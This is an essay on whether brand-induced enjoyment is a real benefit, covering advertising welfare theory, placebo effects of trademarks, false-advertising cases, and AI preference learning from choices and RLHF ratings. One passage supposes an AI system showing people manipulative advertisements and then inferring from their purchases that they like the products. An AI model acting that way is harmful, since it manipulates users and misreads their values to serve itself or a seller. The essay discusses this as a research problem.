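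In *Advertising and Welfare*, Carl Shapiro (1980) pointed out a different gap in the argument. It fails when there is more than one consumer, because it assumes that the people who were already buying still value the product most after advertising changes tastes. Suppose Ann buys the last jar of coffee for $5 and Ben doesn't like coffee. After the campaign, Ben would pay $9 and Ann would still pay only $5, so when the price goes up, Ben buys the jar instead. The company has sold no more coffee, but the jar has gone to someone who, by the new tastes, values it $4 more than Ann does.

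In some cases, however, the buyer loses whichever tastes we judge by. Steedman, in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, imagines two parties who trade two goods whose total supply is fixed. The seller uses up some of its goods on promotion, which makes the buyer keener on what the seller offers and so gets the seller better terms. If the seller ends up consuming more of both goods, the buyer must end up with less of both, because the total hasn't grown. Steedman concludes that the buyer is worse off by the old tastes, the new tastes or any other standard preferences. But if the promotion makes the goods themselves more enjoyable, Fisher and McGowan's objection applies here too, and the buyer might prefer a smaller amount that she enjoys more.

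### The advertisement as part of the product

In *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, Becker and Murphy (1993) avoid choosing between old and new tastes by assuming that people have stable preferences about both advertisements and products. They treat an advertisement and the product it promotes as complements, which means that having more of one makes people want the other more. Murphy's example, in Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, is that going to the movies makes people want popcorn. Becker and Murphy ask why economists should say that an advertisement changes tastes when they don't say that about a horror film or an expensive car.

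The theory also fits a well-known finding that people paid more attention to advertisements for a car after they had bought it. This would be odd if advertisements only gave people information for choosing a car, but it makes sense if owning the car makes its advertisements more enjoyable.

In economics, an advertisement, like anything else, is a "good" if people would pay to see it and a "bad" if they would pay to avoid it or accept it only in return for compensation, even if no money changes hands. According to Bagwell, if an advertisement is a good and more of it wouldn't raise the product's price, a monopolist will supply too little of it, because some of the benefit goes to customers rather than the company. Dixit and Norman's conclusion therefore doesn't hold for all advertising.

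An advertisement can fail this test and still sell the product. Suppose we measure a teenager's contentment in dollars. Before a campaign, she is at 100 with her old trainers and would be at 105 with a new pair. The new pair costs $10, so she doesn't buy it. The campaign makes the old pair look shabby, which leaves her at 90 with the old pair and 102 with the new one. The new pair is now worth $12 to her, so buying it for $10 is sensible. But after paying, she is at 92, which is $8 worse than if the campaign had never run.

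A researcher who arrived after the campaign would find that she got $12 more enjoyment from the brand than from her old shoes. That figure is accurate, but the campaign created most of the difference by making her enjoy her old shoes less. The low prices in the scanner study of wine raised the same problem.

In Chicago Booth's account, Becker and Murphy argue that radio and television advertisements tend to lower viewers' well-being, for example by causing anxiety or envy, and that the programmes compensate people for watching the advertisements. J. K. Galbraith had argued that advertising manufactures wants, and some people thought Becker had refuted him. In a blog post written after Galbraith's death in 2006, the economist John Quiggin replied that Becker and Murphy's model supports Galbraith in most respects. Shoes that make someone feel like a basketball star are worth more to him, but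 an advertisement that makes him unhappy with his other possessions, or with a rival's shoes, sells the advertised shoes just as well.

Quiggin argues that most advertising is a bad by the payment test. People watch television advertisements in exchange for the programmes. He calls billboards "an unmitigated bad" because people who wanted to see them would buy tickets, as they do for concerts, and those who don't get nothing in return. He suggests taxing billboards at rates similar to those television stations charge advertisers. One reader replied that outdoor advertising pays for bus shelters and helps fund public transport, which would make it more like television than Quiggin allows.

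The test is more convincing for the experience of seeing an advertisement than for the brand it helps to build. A viewer who changes channels is judging thirty dull seconds. She may not know that the advertisement would make her coffee a little more pleasant for the next year, and if she doesn't, her refusal to watch isn't evidence about that benefit. In theory, what she would pay should include every later effect on her enjoyment, good or bad, but few people can predict how an advertisement will influence them. Even if most television advertisements fail the test as entertainment, that wouldn't show that customers would be better off if brands had no associations.

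### When choices change with the frame

A frame is any feature of how an option is presented that leaves the option itself unchanged. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, the economist from the 2008 wine study, propose a way to judge people's welfare when their choices depend on the frame. They begin with a cautious rule that one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the frame. If she picks the first in some frames and the second in others, the rule doesn't rank them.

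Suppose a shopper would pay up to 50 cents more for a branded yogurt than for the store's own after reading an ingredient comparison, and up to $2 more after watching an advertisement. If the brand costs 30 cents extra, she would choose it either way, so it is better for her. If it costs $2.50 extra, she would choose the store's own yogurt either way, so the brand is worse for her. At $1 extra, her choice depends on what she saw last, and the rule gives no answer. By this rule, the brand is worth somewhere between 50 cents and $2 to her.

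A wide range may be too vague to be useful. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an economist to set aside choices made in a particular frame if there is evidence, apart from the choices themselves, that the person misunderstood the options or was not processing information properly. Their example is an American in London who looks left before crossing the road, although traffic comes from the right. He wanted to cross safely and made a mistake about how to do it, so nobody would conclude that he enjoys the danger.

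Their approach gives a reason to ignore the choice of someone who pays more for branded aspirin because she thinks it contains a stronger drug, but not the choice of someone who knows that the tablets are the same and likes the packet. An economist can set aside a frame only with evidence about what the person noticed, believed or remembered, not just because it leads people to spend more than he thinks sensible.

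However, to use this method, the economist must decide what counts as a frame and what counts as part of the option. If the label only affects the shopper's choice at the shelf, it is a frame, and she has made two conflicting choices about the same yogurt. But if the label also makes the yogurt more pleasant at breakfast, we could treat labelled and unlabelled yogurt as different options. She can then prefer the brand when she'll see the label at home, and the store's yogurt when she'll eat it from a plain bowl, without contradicting herself. Which description is right depends on whether the label changes the experience, and on whether we think an experience caused that way belongs in the calculation, so we can't settle it with a rule about choices.

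### Experts as the standard

One way to find out what people would choose if they weren't mistaken is to look at what experts buy, since they are unlikely to make the same mistake. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), by Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, compared the shopping of experts with that of other households. Pharmacists bought national-brand headache remedies instead of the store brand only 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average shopper. For basics such as salt and sugar, the national-brand share of chefs' purchases was 12 percentage points lower than that of similar people who were not chefs.

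If everyone bought headache remedies as pharmacists do, the national brands' share would fall by 17 percentage points, or about two-thirds. The researchers interpret such gaps as a sign that many people pay extra because they lack information. They extended the comparison to 50 categories of health products and 241 of food and drink. Mistakes seemed to explain a sizeable part of the brand premium for health products, but a much smaller part for most food and drink.

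The method assumes that experts differ from similar shoppers mainly in what they know, so other people would buy what experts buy if they knew as much. If that assumption holds, the method has the advantage of not needing a theory of which tastes are sensible. It also allows for informed people who like brands, since pharmacists still bought them 9% of the time.

It can miss a benefit that only uninformed people get. A pharmacist who knows that two tablets contain the same drug may get equal relief from both. Someone who trusts only the famous brand may get more relief from it, and so has a reason to buy it that the pharmacist lacks. Informed-desire theories of well-being face the same problem.

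The size of this missing benefit is unclear for headaches. Sipe's *A Fragility Theory of Trademark Functionality* (2021) describes an experiment in which people with frequent headaches took tablets labelled as either Nurofen or generic ibuprofen. Half the tablets under each label were placebos. With the generic label, the placebos worked much less well than the real drug. With the Nurofen label, people reported similarly high relief from both, and the placebos did as well as the real drug with the generic label. So the real drug seems to have worked about equally well under either name, and a shopper choosing between two real painkillers might lose little by buying the cheaper one. Branthwaite and Cooper's older headache study is some evidence against this.

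If people who do get extra relief from a brand were taught what pharmacists know, they might come to trust the cheap tablet as much as the famous one and get the same relief for less money. Or the famous tablet might start to feel as ordinary as the cheap one, and they would save money but have worse headaches. They would switch to the store brand in both cases, so sales figures wouldn't show which had happened. Researchers would need to ask them about their headaches before and after the teaching.

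### When a brand adds $2 of enjoyment and $3 to the price

Suppose the extra enjoyment is real and we know how much it is worth. A store sells plain chocolate bars for $4 each, which is what they cost to supply. A famous firm sells identical bars for $7. The firm's name adds enjoyment worth $2 per bar to a typical buyer, meaning she would pay $2 extra if she knew exactly how much more she would enjoy the bar.

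She pays $3 extra for the name and gets $2 of enjoyment from it, so she is $1 worse off than if she had bought the plain bar. She may have misjudged how much she would enjoy the name, as many shoppers in the supermarket taste test misjudged which product they would like. The firm gains $3, so if the brand costs nothing to maintain, she and the firm are $2 better off in total, and the only disagreement is about who gets that $2. Another buyer who gets $4 of enjoyment from the name would gain $1 at the same price.

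Brands cost money to maintain, though. If the firm spends $2.50 per bar on advertising to keep the name attractive, it still makes an extra 50 cents. But the buyer and the firm together are now 50 cents worse off than if she had bought plain chocolate, because the advertising used $2.50 of resources to produce $2 of real enjoyment.

Competition might force the firm to charge only $1 more than the store. If the enjoyment comes from the name alone, the buyer now gains $1, and the firm gains $1 instead of $3. The price cut moves $2 from the firm to the buyer without reducing anyone's enjoyment.

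The result is different if the enjoyment depends on the high price. Suppose that a bar costing $3 more than the plain price gives $2 more enjoyment than a bar at the plain price, and one costing $1 more gives only 50 cents more. If the firm cuts the extra charge from $3 to $1, the buyer saves $2 but loses $1.50 of enjoyment, so she is only 50 cents better off.

| Case, compared with buying the plain bar | Buyer | Firm | Total |
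|---|---|---|---|
| $3 extra, brand costs nothing to maintain | −$1.00 | +$3.00 | +$2.00 |
| $3 extra, with $2.50 of advertising per bar | −$1.00 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| $1 extra, enjoyment comes from the name | +$1.00 | +$1.00 | +$2.00 |
| $1 extra, enjoyment depends on the price (no advertising cost) | −$0.50 | +$1.00 | +$0.50 |

When the enjoyment depends on the price, a high price can maximize the total benefit but leave the buyer worse off. She gains from the brand only if the extra enjoyment is worth more than the extra money. With these numbers it never is, so her best choice is the plain bar. If she enjoys the name regardless of the price, she can gain from the brand by waiting for a sale.

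In the 2017 wine study, the stated price affected ratings whether or not the tasters had to pay it. In principle, a shop could therefore charge $7 for a chocolate bar and refund $3 afterwards without announcing it beforehand, and the customer would have both the enjoyment of a $7 bar and the refund. This would probably stop working once she expected the refund, because she would then think of the chocolate as a $4 bar.

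### What trademark law protects

A trademark is a word, symbol or design that identifies where a product comes from, and the law stops other sellers from using it in ways that confuse people. The usual economic justification is that trademarks save people the trouble of investigating every product and give companies a reason to maintain quality. But many legal scholars have criticised companies for using trademarks to manipulate buyers. In *Placebo Marks*, Linford (2020) replies that some of this influence helps buyers.

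Much of his evidence comes from experiments by Aaron Garvey and colleagues. In one, people putted from three distances with the same putter under different labels. They needed 1.91 strokes on average when it was labelled Nike, 2.36 when it was labelled Starter, a less admired sports brand, and 2.49 when it had no label. In another, people who thought their foam earplugs came from 3M answered an average of 2.88 out of five maths questions correctly, compared with 2.39 for people with unbranded earplugs. A Gucci label didn't help people putt, so the effect seems to depend on a reputation for performance rather than general prestige.

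A brand can also make performance worse. Among people who believed that stress helps them perform, those who thought they were using a study app from Kaplan, a test-preparation company, got about one fewer question right than those with an unknown app. The Kaplan group got about one more right only among people who believed that stress harms performance. Garvey and colleagues suggest that a trusted brand calms people, which doesn't help those who rely on being nervous. In other researchers' study of a racing game, people tended to have either their fastest or their slowest race in a car with Red Bull's logo.

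Linford concludes that reforms meant to stop all manipulation could also remove these benefits. He adds that the effect disappears when people think the product is discounted, so making branded goods compete harder on price may sometimes reduce what their users get from them. As an argument on behalf of buyers, this has the same weakness as the last row of the table. A golfer who putts better with a $200 club has gained something, but he might have preferred to keep the money, and the club won't help him win if his opponents buy it too.

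Sipe thinks these effects create a problem within trademark law. The law does not let anyone use a trademark to monopolise a useful feature of a product, because trademarks, unlike patents, can last for ever. Courts define a useful feature as one essential to the product's purpose or one that affects its cost or quality. If a name makes a painkiller work better, it affects quality, so under this definition it seems that no company should own the name.

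Courts have not followed the definition that far. When the maker of the stomach medicine Pepto-Bismol sued a rival for copying its ingredients and pink colour, the court allowed the copying because a pleasing colour could help settle an upset stomach, which made the pink useful. But the maker kept its exclusive right to the name, even though the name may have soothed people in the same way. Makers of generic Adderall, a drug for attention disorders, may likewise copy the tablets' shape and colour but not the name.

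Sipe's solution is to ask whether a feature would still work if every company used it. Ibuprofen relieves pain no matter how many firms make it, and a soothing colour works the same way, so any company should be free to use them. Other effects are fragile, because copying destroys them. A Louis Vuitton pattern can't show that its owner is rich once anyone can print it, so letting everyone use it would give nobody that benefit. On this theory, the law can protect a name whose effect depends on only one company using it.

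How fragile a name's placebo effect is depends on what people believe. In Garvey's experiments, the Nike label worked on a putter that Nike may not have made, because the golfers didn't know that. But Linford describes a study in which students who thought their computer mouse was counterfeit did worse in a game and reported more disgust. Handling a supposedly fake Parker pen also led people to make more mistakes later with one they believed was real. If anyone could use a famous name and everyone knew this, the name might well stop helping people, as Sipe's theory requires.

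None of this requires a company to deserve its reputation. Sipe (2026) argues in *Trademasks* that trademark law lets owners use names to hide information as well as to provide it. After a 1996 crash that killed 110 people, the airline ValuJet bought a smaller rival, AirTran, and took its name. The restaurant chain Chili's sold its usual chicken wings on delivery apps under the name It's Just Wings. Companies can also keep a respected name while letting quality fall. Trademark law covers whether a seller has the right to use a name, not whether customers' beliefs about the product are still true, and customers can't sue under the main American trademark statute.

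A buyer's pleasure can therefore change from a benefit based on a true belief to one based on a false belief without anyone breaking trademark law. Sipe expects customers to correct many of these mistakes themselves, since people who keep getting bad boots eventually stop trusting the brand. This is less likely when quality is hard to judge, and in those cases he relies on consumer-protection law to make companies disclose more.

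### Satisfied customers and false claims

Under consumer-protection law, enjoyment counts less in a seller's favour. Anup Malani argued in *Regulation with Placebo Effects* (2008) that it should count for more. He recommended that regulators consider placebo effects when approving drugs, and that companies accused of false advertising be allowed to offer evidence of such effects in their defence. If believing a claim really reduced a customer's pain, treating the product as worthless would leave out something she cares about.

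American courts have mostly taken the opposite view. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Pantron I Corp.* (1994), an appeals court held that it is false advertising to call a product effective if it works only through the placebo effect, even if some customers get good results. A federal court in California relied on that decision in 2017, when buyers of the drink 5-hour Energy sued its makers (Tushnet, 2017, *In re 5-hour ENERGY Marketing & Sales Practices Litig*). The buyers said that the drink gave them a few minutes of energy at most, not the promised five hours, and that they had a "crash" afterwards, although the label said "no crash".

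One of them had used the drink up to 1,300 times. The makers argued that people who kept buying it couldn't have been harmed, and that after the first bottle they were relying on their own experience, not the label. The court replied that repeat purchases don't prove a lack of injury, and that "what the product actually did" matters most, not how customers felt about it. It distinguished the drink from a lipstick that promises to last for 24 hours, because a buyer can quickly see whether lipstick has worn off, while someone who takes a supplement may feel a placebo effect for a while before realising that the product doesn't work.

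The ruling left a jury to decide whether these customers had been harmed, and the judge doubted that people who had bought several hundred bottles could complain about their later purchases. Buyers may also have understood the name differently. LexBlog describes litigation over the drink in which a court refused to let customers sue as a group, mainly because they lacked common evidence of how people had responded to the promise of five hours of energy.

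The court's contrast between what a product does and how people feel about it is also hard to apply to an energy drink. Linford cites an experiment in which motivated people who drank a fake energy drink had faster reflexes and higher blood pressure. If belief produces alertness, in one sense the drink did something. But the drink was labeled as lasting five hours, and researchers can check how long the alertness lasts and whether a cheaper drink with the same label would produce as much.

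A rule that fully credited placebo effects would also reward sellers for false claims, since a bolder lie might produce more relief. The seller of an honestly labeled drug that worked could then lose customers to a sugar pill. Malani's proposal makes most sense when the seller can produce the benefit without saying anything false, as the doctors in the open-label placebo trials did. A Nike logo on a putter is closer to those trials than to a false promise of energy, because the logo contains no specific claim a court could test, even if the golfer expects too much of it.

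Repeat purchases can be weak evidence even of satisfaction. In a case Deepak Gupta describes, the maker of Supple, a drink for arthritis, pointed to customers' testimonials and continued orders. Some of those orders came from customers who had not cancelled an automatic subscription. Gupta argued in his brief that favourable testimonials wouldn't prove anything beyond a placebo effect, and might even show that a fraud was succeeding.

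## Can an AI tell a taste from a bias by watching what people choose?

An AI can't tell a taste from a bias only by watching what people choose. Repeat buyers of 5-hour Energy might have kept buying it because they enjoyed it or because they still believed a false promise, and their orders would look the same either way. To tell which, an observer also has to assume something about what people value.

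In *Three anchorings*, Stuart Armstrong, who studies how AI systems could learn human values, compares three ways of changing what people will pay for chocolates. In the first, an experimenter asks people whether they would pay an amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then what they would really pay. The digits influence the answer, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the second, the seller is either polite or very rude. In the third, the chocolates are either delicious or disgusting. Anchoring is an experimental finding, but Armstrong has not tested his predictions that people would pay less to the rude seller and less for the disgusting chocolates.

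In each case, changing one detail changes the price, but almost everyone calls the first effect a bias and the third a taste. People disagree about the second because many buyers think it is reasonable to care how a seller treats them, even though the seller's manners don't affect the chocolates.

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong suggests that rationality is mainly a theory about what shouldn't matter. Nobody thinks a man is irrational for preferring cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because the time of day seems a good reason to switch. Armstrong also imagines the seller insulting or complimenting customers while the whole world watches. It then seems perfectly rational to him to let the seller's behaviour affect the price, since the buyer's reputation is at stake.

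A brand could belong with any of the three. A false price tag on a glass of wine is like the random digits, because it gives the drinker no information about the wine. The badge on a football shirt is more like the flavour, since it is what the supporter came to buy. A firm's treatment of its workers is closer to the seller's manners. An AI therefore can't apply one rule to all brand names, and has to account for why the name affects this buyer.

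### Different values, same choices

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what a person values from what she does. Most assume that she chooses well, apart from random error. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens without that assumption. They model a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each outcome to her, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all her mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together.

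Suppose a shopper will pay up to $3.00 for a plain chocolate bar and up to $3.50 for a branded one. Two explanations fit.

| Explanation | Plain bar | Branded bar |
|---|---|---|
| She values the brand and chooses well | Flavour worth $3.00 | Flavour worth $2.50, plus $1.00 for the name |
| She values only flavour and the brand sways her | Flavour worth $3.00 | Flavour worth $2.50, which she overestimates by $1.00 |

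Both explanations predict the same purchase at every pair of prices, but an AI that shops for her needs to know which one is true. If both bars cost $2.00, it should buy the branded one under the first explanation and the plain one under the second. If it guesses wrong, she loses 50 cents' worth of value.

Watching the shopper for longer wouldn't help, because the problem remains even if the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any values, there is a possible planner that ignores the values and produces the behaviour. The shopper might even hate chocolate and always pick what she wants least. The potential harm is also large because, whatever the AI does for her, her behaviour fits some values under which the AI would fall short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

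This could already be a practical problem in advertising. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system might show people manipulative advertisements, record their purchases and infer that they really like the products.

### Preferring the simpler explanation

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. In the chocolate example, "she values the brand" seems simpler than "she values flavour but makes a systematic mistake", so this rule would count her preference for the brand as a taste.

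But the rule would also count the effect of the random digits as a taste. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) describes an auction at which the announcer mentions a random number before the bidding. One bidder's offers drift towards the number because of anchoring. Another makes identical offers because he enjoys naming prices close to numbers he has just heard. The second bidder makes no mistakes, and Armstrong argues that an explanation without mistakes will always be simpler.

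His auction also includes a case much like brand-induced enjoyment. A bidder offers more for milk chocolate, which the announcer calls "sweet", than for dark chocolate, which he calls "sour". She may prefer milk chocolate, she may prefer dark but be biased towards anything with a pleasant description, or she may prefer dark but really enjoy chocolate more when someone describes it as sweet. Each of these three explanations fits with either explanation of the random number, so six combinations of values and biases produce the same bids.

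Armstrong and Mindermann give a more general argument, which defines the simplest explanation as the one that the shortest computer program can express. A program that describes the shopper as wanting nothing and then lists everything she does is hardly longer than the list. Any sensible explanation can also be reversed, so that she has the opposite values and always does what is worst by them, and this adds almost nothing to the program's length. A realistic explanation, however, has to specify how strongly each bias affects her, including details such as why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

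Critics have correctly replied that this last step is only a conjecture. Human behaviour comes from a complicated brain, so a realistic account of a person's values and mistakes might be the shortest description of what she does. The argument also seems to prove too much, since physicists find simple laws even though someone could "explain" the universe as a list of every event plus a law that everything on the list happens.

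The reversed twin is harder to dismiss because it stays about as simple as the sensible explanation, no matter how short that explanation is. Physics is also less worrying because physicists mostly want to predict events. A shop that only wants to predict sales doesn't need to separate its customers' values from their mistakes, but an assistant that chooses for them does.

### Testing people as well as watching them

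An obvious next experiment is to have the announcer let bidders pick the random number. Someone who enjoys matching numbers might ask for a low one, to get both the satisfaction and a low price. Someone who knows she is prone to anchoring might ask for the price she already had in mind, to cancel the effect. Armstrong agrees that we would find this informative, but only because we already assume that people want to keep their money and would rather not be anchored. An AI would need those assumptions built in.

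Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, work out mathematically what experiments can add. Their idealised user keeps choosing among options, learns from how each one turns out and favours those that seem best so far. Some users misperceive the results. In an invented example, one café makes good coffee 60% of the time and another 40%, and a customer takes half of all bad cups for good ones. The cafés then seem to her to be good this often:

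0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 80%

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%.

She will choose exactly as an unbiased customer would if the cafés really made good coffee 80% and 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which customer he is watching.

They get a more hopeful result for confirmation bias, where the surer the customer is that a café is good, the more of its bad cups she ignores. Such a customer can get stuck with the worse café for ever. The observer can test for this by arranging for her to get bad coffee there many times in a row. An unbiased customer gives up on the café, while a biased one who was confident enough at the start keeps choosing it. With a long enough run of bad cups, the observer can tell them apart as reliably as he likes. The test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on belief. If a customer recognises every bad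 cup and only sometimes misses a good one, the observer learns nothing from a run of bad cups, because it looks the same to her as to anyone else.

Even where the test works, it assumes that the customer wants good coffee. It would also classify a woman as biased if she kept going back because her brother owns the café. And if a customer enjoys a bad cup because she believes it is good, it isn't clear that she has made a mistake.

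People's choices may also improve with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning to get what she wants. They prove that some methods will recover her preferences under certain conditions, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. These results are more useful for inferring the preferences of a newcomer to wine, whose mistakes fade with experience, than for dealing with a label effect that never fades.

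### The modeller and the assessor

In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong proposes taking the missing assumptions from people's models of themselves and each other. He later worked through a small example of how this could separate anchoring from taste.

A woman watches a film scene and then says what she would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one version, a character deciding what to pay spins a wheel that lands on either 1p or £100. In another, a character eats the bar, and the woman sees whether it has nuts in it. She offers £1 after seeing 1p or no nuts and £3 after seeing £100 or nuts, so her offers follow the same pattern in both versions.

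Armstrong supposes that her mind has two parts, a modeller and an assessor, and that both receive the film and the question. The modeller picks out the important facts and sends them to the assessor. The assessor sends back a price, and the modeller announces it.

After the wheel scene, the modeller sends only the question of what a chocolate bar is worth. The assessor still answers £1 or £3, because it has also seen the wheel. After the nut scene, the modeller sends the same question along with whether the bar has nuts, and the assessor answers £1 without nuts and £3 with them.

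Armstrong then assumes that facts the modeller doesn't pass on are not part of the person's reward. The wheel changed the price, but the modeller didn't pass on any facts about it, so its effect is a bias. The modeller did pass on facts about the nuts, so the person's liking for them is probably a taste.

Armstrong also imagines a creature that makes the same offers as the woman but has a different mind, so no record of purchases could distinguish the two. Its modeller passes on the number from the wheel and leaves out the nuts. By the same assumption, this creature values high numbers and has an irrational bias about nuts. He accepts that conclusion, though he wouldn't call the creature human.

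To use the method on a real person, researchers would have to find these parts in a brain and know what the signals between them mean. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet with a hand that loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards. She may want the money and be judging by the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win and be judging by his confidence. If her reasoning were a computer program with a part correctly labelled "estimate from the cards", someone could read it and tell which explanation was right, but the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

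### Two wine buyers

Maya and Tom would each pay £30 for a famous wine and £20 for the same wine in a plain bottle. Maya openly wants the famous name. Tom believes he is judging flavour alone, though he always sees the label before he drinks.

Maya's modeller passes both the wine and its name to her assessor, so her extra £10 is a taste. Tom's modeller passes on only the wine, but the label reaches his assessor anyway, so his extra £10 is a bias. An AI that shopped for them on this basis would buy the famous bottle for Maya and the plain one for Tom, which sounds sensible.

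But the label may have changed the flavour that Tom experiences. Flavour is one of the facts he considers important, and the wine tastes better to him from the famous bottle. If the AI brings him the plain one, he will enjoy it less. Armstrong's example avoids this problem because the woman names her price without eating any chocolate, so the wheel can't have affected how it tastes.

Maya's case is also less clear than it looks. She may want the name only because she thinks famous wines taste better. If so, she values flavour, and the name is poor evidence of it, since most people in large blind tastings don't prefer the expensive wines. A fact can be on the modeller's list even if the person doesn't value it for its own sake.

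Now suppose Tom cares about the wine's famous name but would never admit it, even to himself. He serves the wine only when his guests can see the bottle, and he makes excuses to avoid blind tastings. If the modeller's list contains only what Tom consciously thinks about, the method classifies his interest in the name as a bias, even though he pursues it with great care. If the list can include hidden aims, the observer has to infer them from Tom's behaviour, which is the problem the model was supposed to solve.

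Asking Tom won't necessarily help. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong points out that people lie and mislead, and that a system trained to detect this would need examples that other people had labelled as lies. The system would then depend on the labellers' honesty and biases.

A better clue is what someone does about an influence once he knows of it. Armstrong extended his model to a person who can block out the random number before naming a price. If she does so whenever she knows about its effect, she is treating the effect as a bias. This is close to reflective endorsement, except that the evidence is an action. Someone could offer Tom a sleeve to cover the label while he tastes. If he is glad to use it, he probably doesn't want to care about the name. If he refuses, he may want to care about it, or he may only dislike having his palate tested. People also change their minds. A philosopher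 who takes heroin might go back and forth for years about whether it gives him something he values.

### What if someone enjoys being anchored?

A woman who keeps paying more after hearing high numbers may enjoy doing so, even if it looks wasteful. The extra money would then buy her pleasure, as a cinema ticket does. If she knows this about herself, her modeller will pass on the number, and Armstrong's assumption will correctly count her paying more as a taste.

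A pleasure is harder to classify when the person doesn't know its cause. The tasters in the wine experiments thought they were responding to the wine, so the price wouldn't be on their list, and under the assumption its effect would count as a bias however much they enjoyed the drink. A hedonist would object that this leaves out a real benefit. A defender of the model could reply that pleasure itself is on the list even when its cause isn't, so the price would matter to the taster as a means to pleasure.

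This reply works better for brands than for anchoring. There is some evidence that labels change what people experience, but nobody has claimed that a random number makes chocolate taste better. That difference is psychological, and records of what people paid don't contain it.

### Liking, wanting and approving

One proposal for AI systems is to measure liking, wanting and approving separately instead of treating preference as a single thing. Liking is the pleasure a person feels. Wanting is what drives them to seek something out. Approving is their judgment that it fits their goals or the kind of person they want to be. A person can have some of these without the others. An addict may want a drug that he no longer likes, and someone on a diet may like and want a cake but not approve of eating it.

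Each has its own rough measure. Facial expressions, body language or questionnaires can serve for liking, choices for wanting, and direct questions for approving. The system then has to combine the results. One formula, with each score out of 100, is

R = −(100 − L)² − (100 − W)² − (100 − A)²,

where L, W and A are liking, wanting and approving. Squaring the gaps means that one very low score counts heavily against an option.

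Suppose Tom scores the two wines like this:

| Wine | Liking | Wanting | Approving | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous bottle | 80 | 90 | 30 | −5,400 |
| Plain bottle | 65 | 65 | 70 | −3,350 |

Each wine's scores add up to 200, so a simple total would rank them equally. The formula ranks the plain bottle higher because Tom strongly disapproves of paying for a name. Ranking by wanting alone or liking alone would put the famous bottle first.

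Measuring all three helps because the system can detect Tom's conflict and ask him about it, whereas his purchases show only that he buys the famous wine. But the measurements don't determine which rule to use, so someone still has to make a value judgment. Each measure also relies on an assumption. Armstrong notes in *What are biases anyway* that reading preferences from actions assumes that people act rationally, and reading them from statements assumes that the statements are accurate.

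### Reasons behind the choice

Some recent work makes assumptions about how people make mistakes, then tries to correct for those mistakes. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) aims to estimate people's biases from their behaviour, using a model of what they attend to. This might suit a shopper who hasn't noticed that two packets contain the same drug. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) assumes that people have true preferences which their biases can obscure, and aims for language models that reason more like a person who has thought carefully. The assumption is reasonable when a rater misses an error in a sum, but for a brand it means treating the preference people have when they can't see the name as the true one, which is the point in dispute.

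Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think we could solve much of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming that people's errors are sensible shortcuts, given their limited time and attention. This assumption, called resource rationality, makes the reversed twin implausible, since carefully choosing what she wants least would save her no effort. It also gives more weight to decisions that people took longer over. If a shopper picks the famous yogurt in a hurry but the store's own when she has time to compare them, she was probably using the brand as a shortcut. If she still picks the famous one after an hour's thought, the brand is more likely to be something she values. But she could still hold a false belief about the yogurt after an hour's thought, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

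People may also have no settled preference to find. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict about harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But checking for consistency wouldn't remove a steady brand effect, because a rater who always adds a point for a famous name is consistent.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a deeper objection to relying on preferences: a preference only ranks one option above another and omits the reason. In their account, a person first judges the options by separate values, then weighs those values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Sometimes she can't weigh them, and neither option is better for her, but they aren't equally good either.

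People's reasons for a choice matter when circumstances change. Suppose one customer buys a family firm's chocolate because she admires the family, and another buys it just because he likes the recipe. The sale of the firm would matter to the first customer but not the second. An AI that had recorded only their preference for the chocolate would treat them alike.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards that suit their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should have a say in setting them. A good shopping assistant might ask Tom whether the name matters to him, and wouldn't pour him a cheap wine from a famous bottle without his agreement. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) shares their doubts about matching preferences but objects that people with bad values could negotiate bad standards, so it proposes a non-negotiable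 minimum standard. With brands, the more likely danger is a commercial interest among the negotiators, since brand owners are among those affected and would benefit from a standard that always counted their customers' enjoyment in full.

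## Should the people who rate AI answers know who made them?

Developers should usually hide the maker's name from people who rate AI answers, whether or not enjoyment caused by a brand is a real benefit. The main reason is that a reward model normally sees only the text of an answer. If the name pleased the rater, training gives the text credit for value that came from the name.

Suppose raters compare answers from two invented assistants, Alder, which is famous, and Birch, which nobody has heard of. With the names hidden, each wins half the time. With the names showing, Alder wins 62% of the time. The log-odds of a win are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, they equal the difference between the two rewards:

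names hidden: ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0

names shown: ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.49.

The label effect therefore equals about 0.49 units of reward, and training will tie that difference to some feature of the text. If Alder's answers usually open with a confident summary and Birch's don't, the reward model will score answers that open that way about 0.49 higher.

If Birch's developers train on these labels, Birch will start to open with confident summaries too, and optimisation can magnify the habit. Its users will still see the name Birch, so they will get none of the pleasure that raters got from seeing Alder's name. Even a hedonist, who counts that pleasure fully as a benefit, can therefore object to training on these labels.

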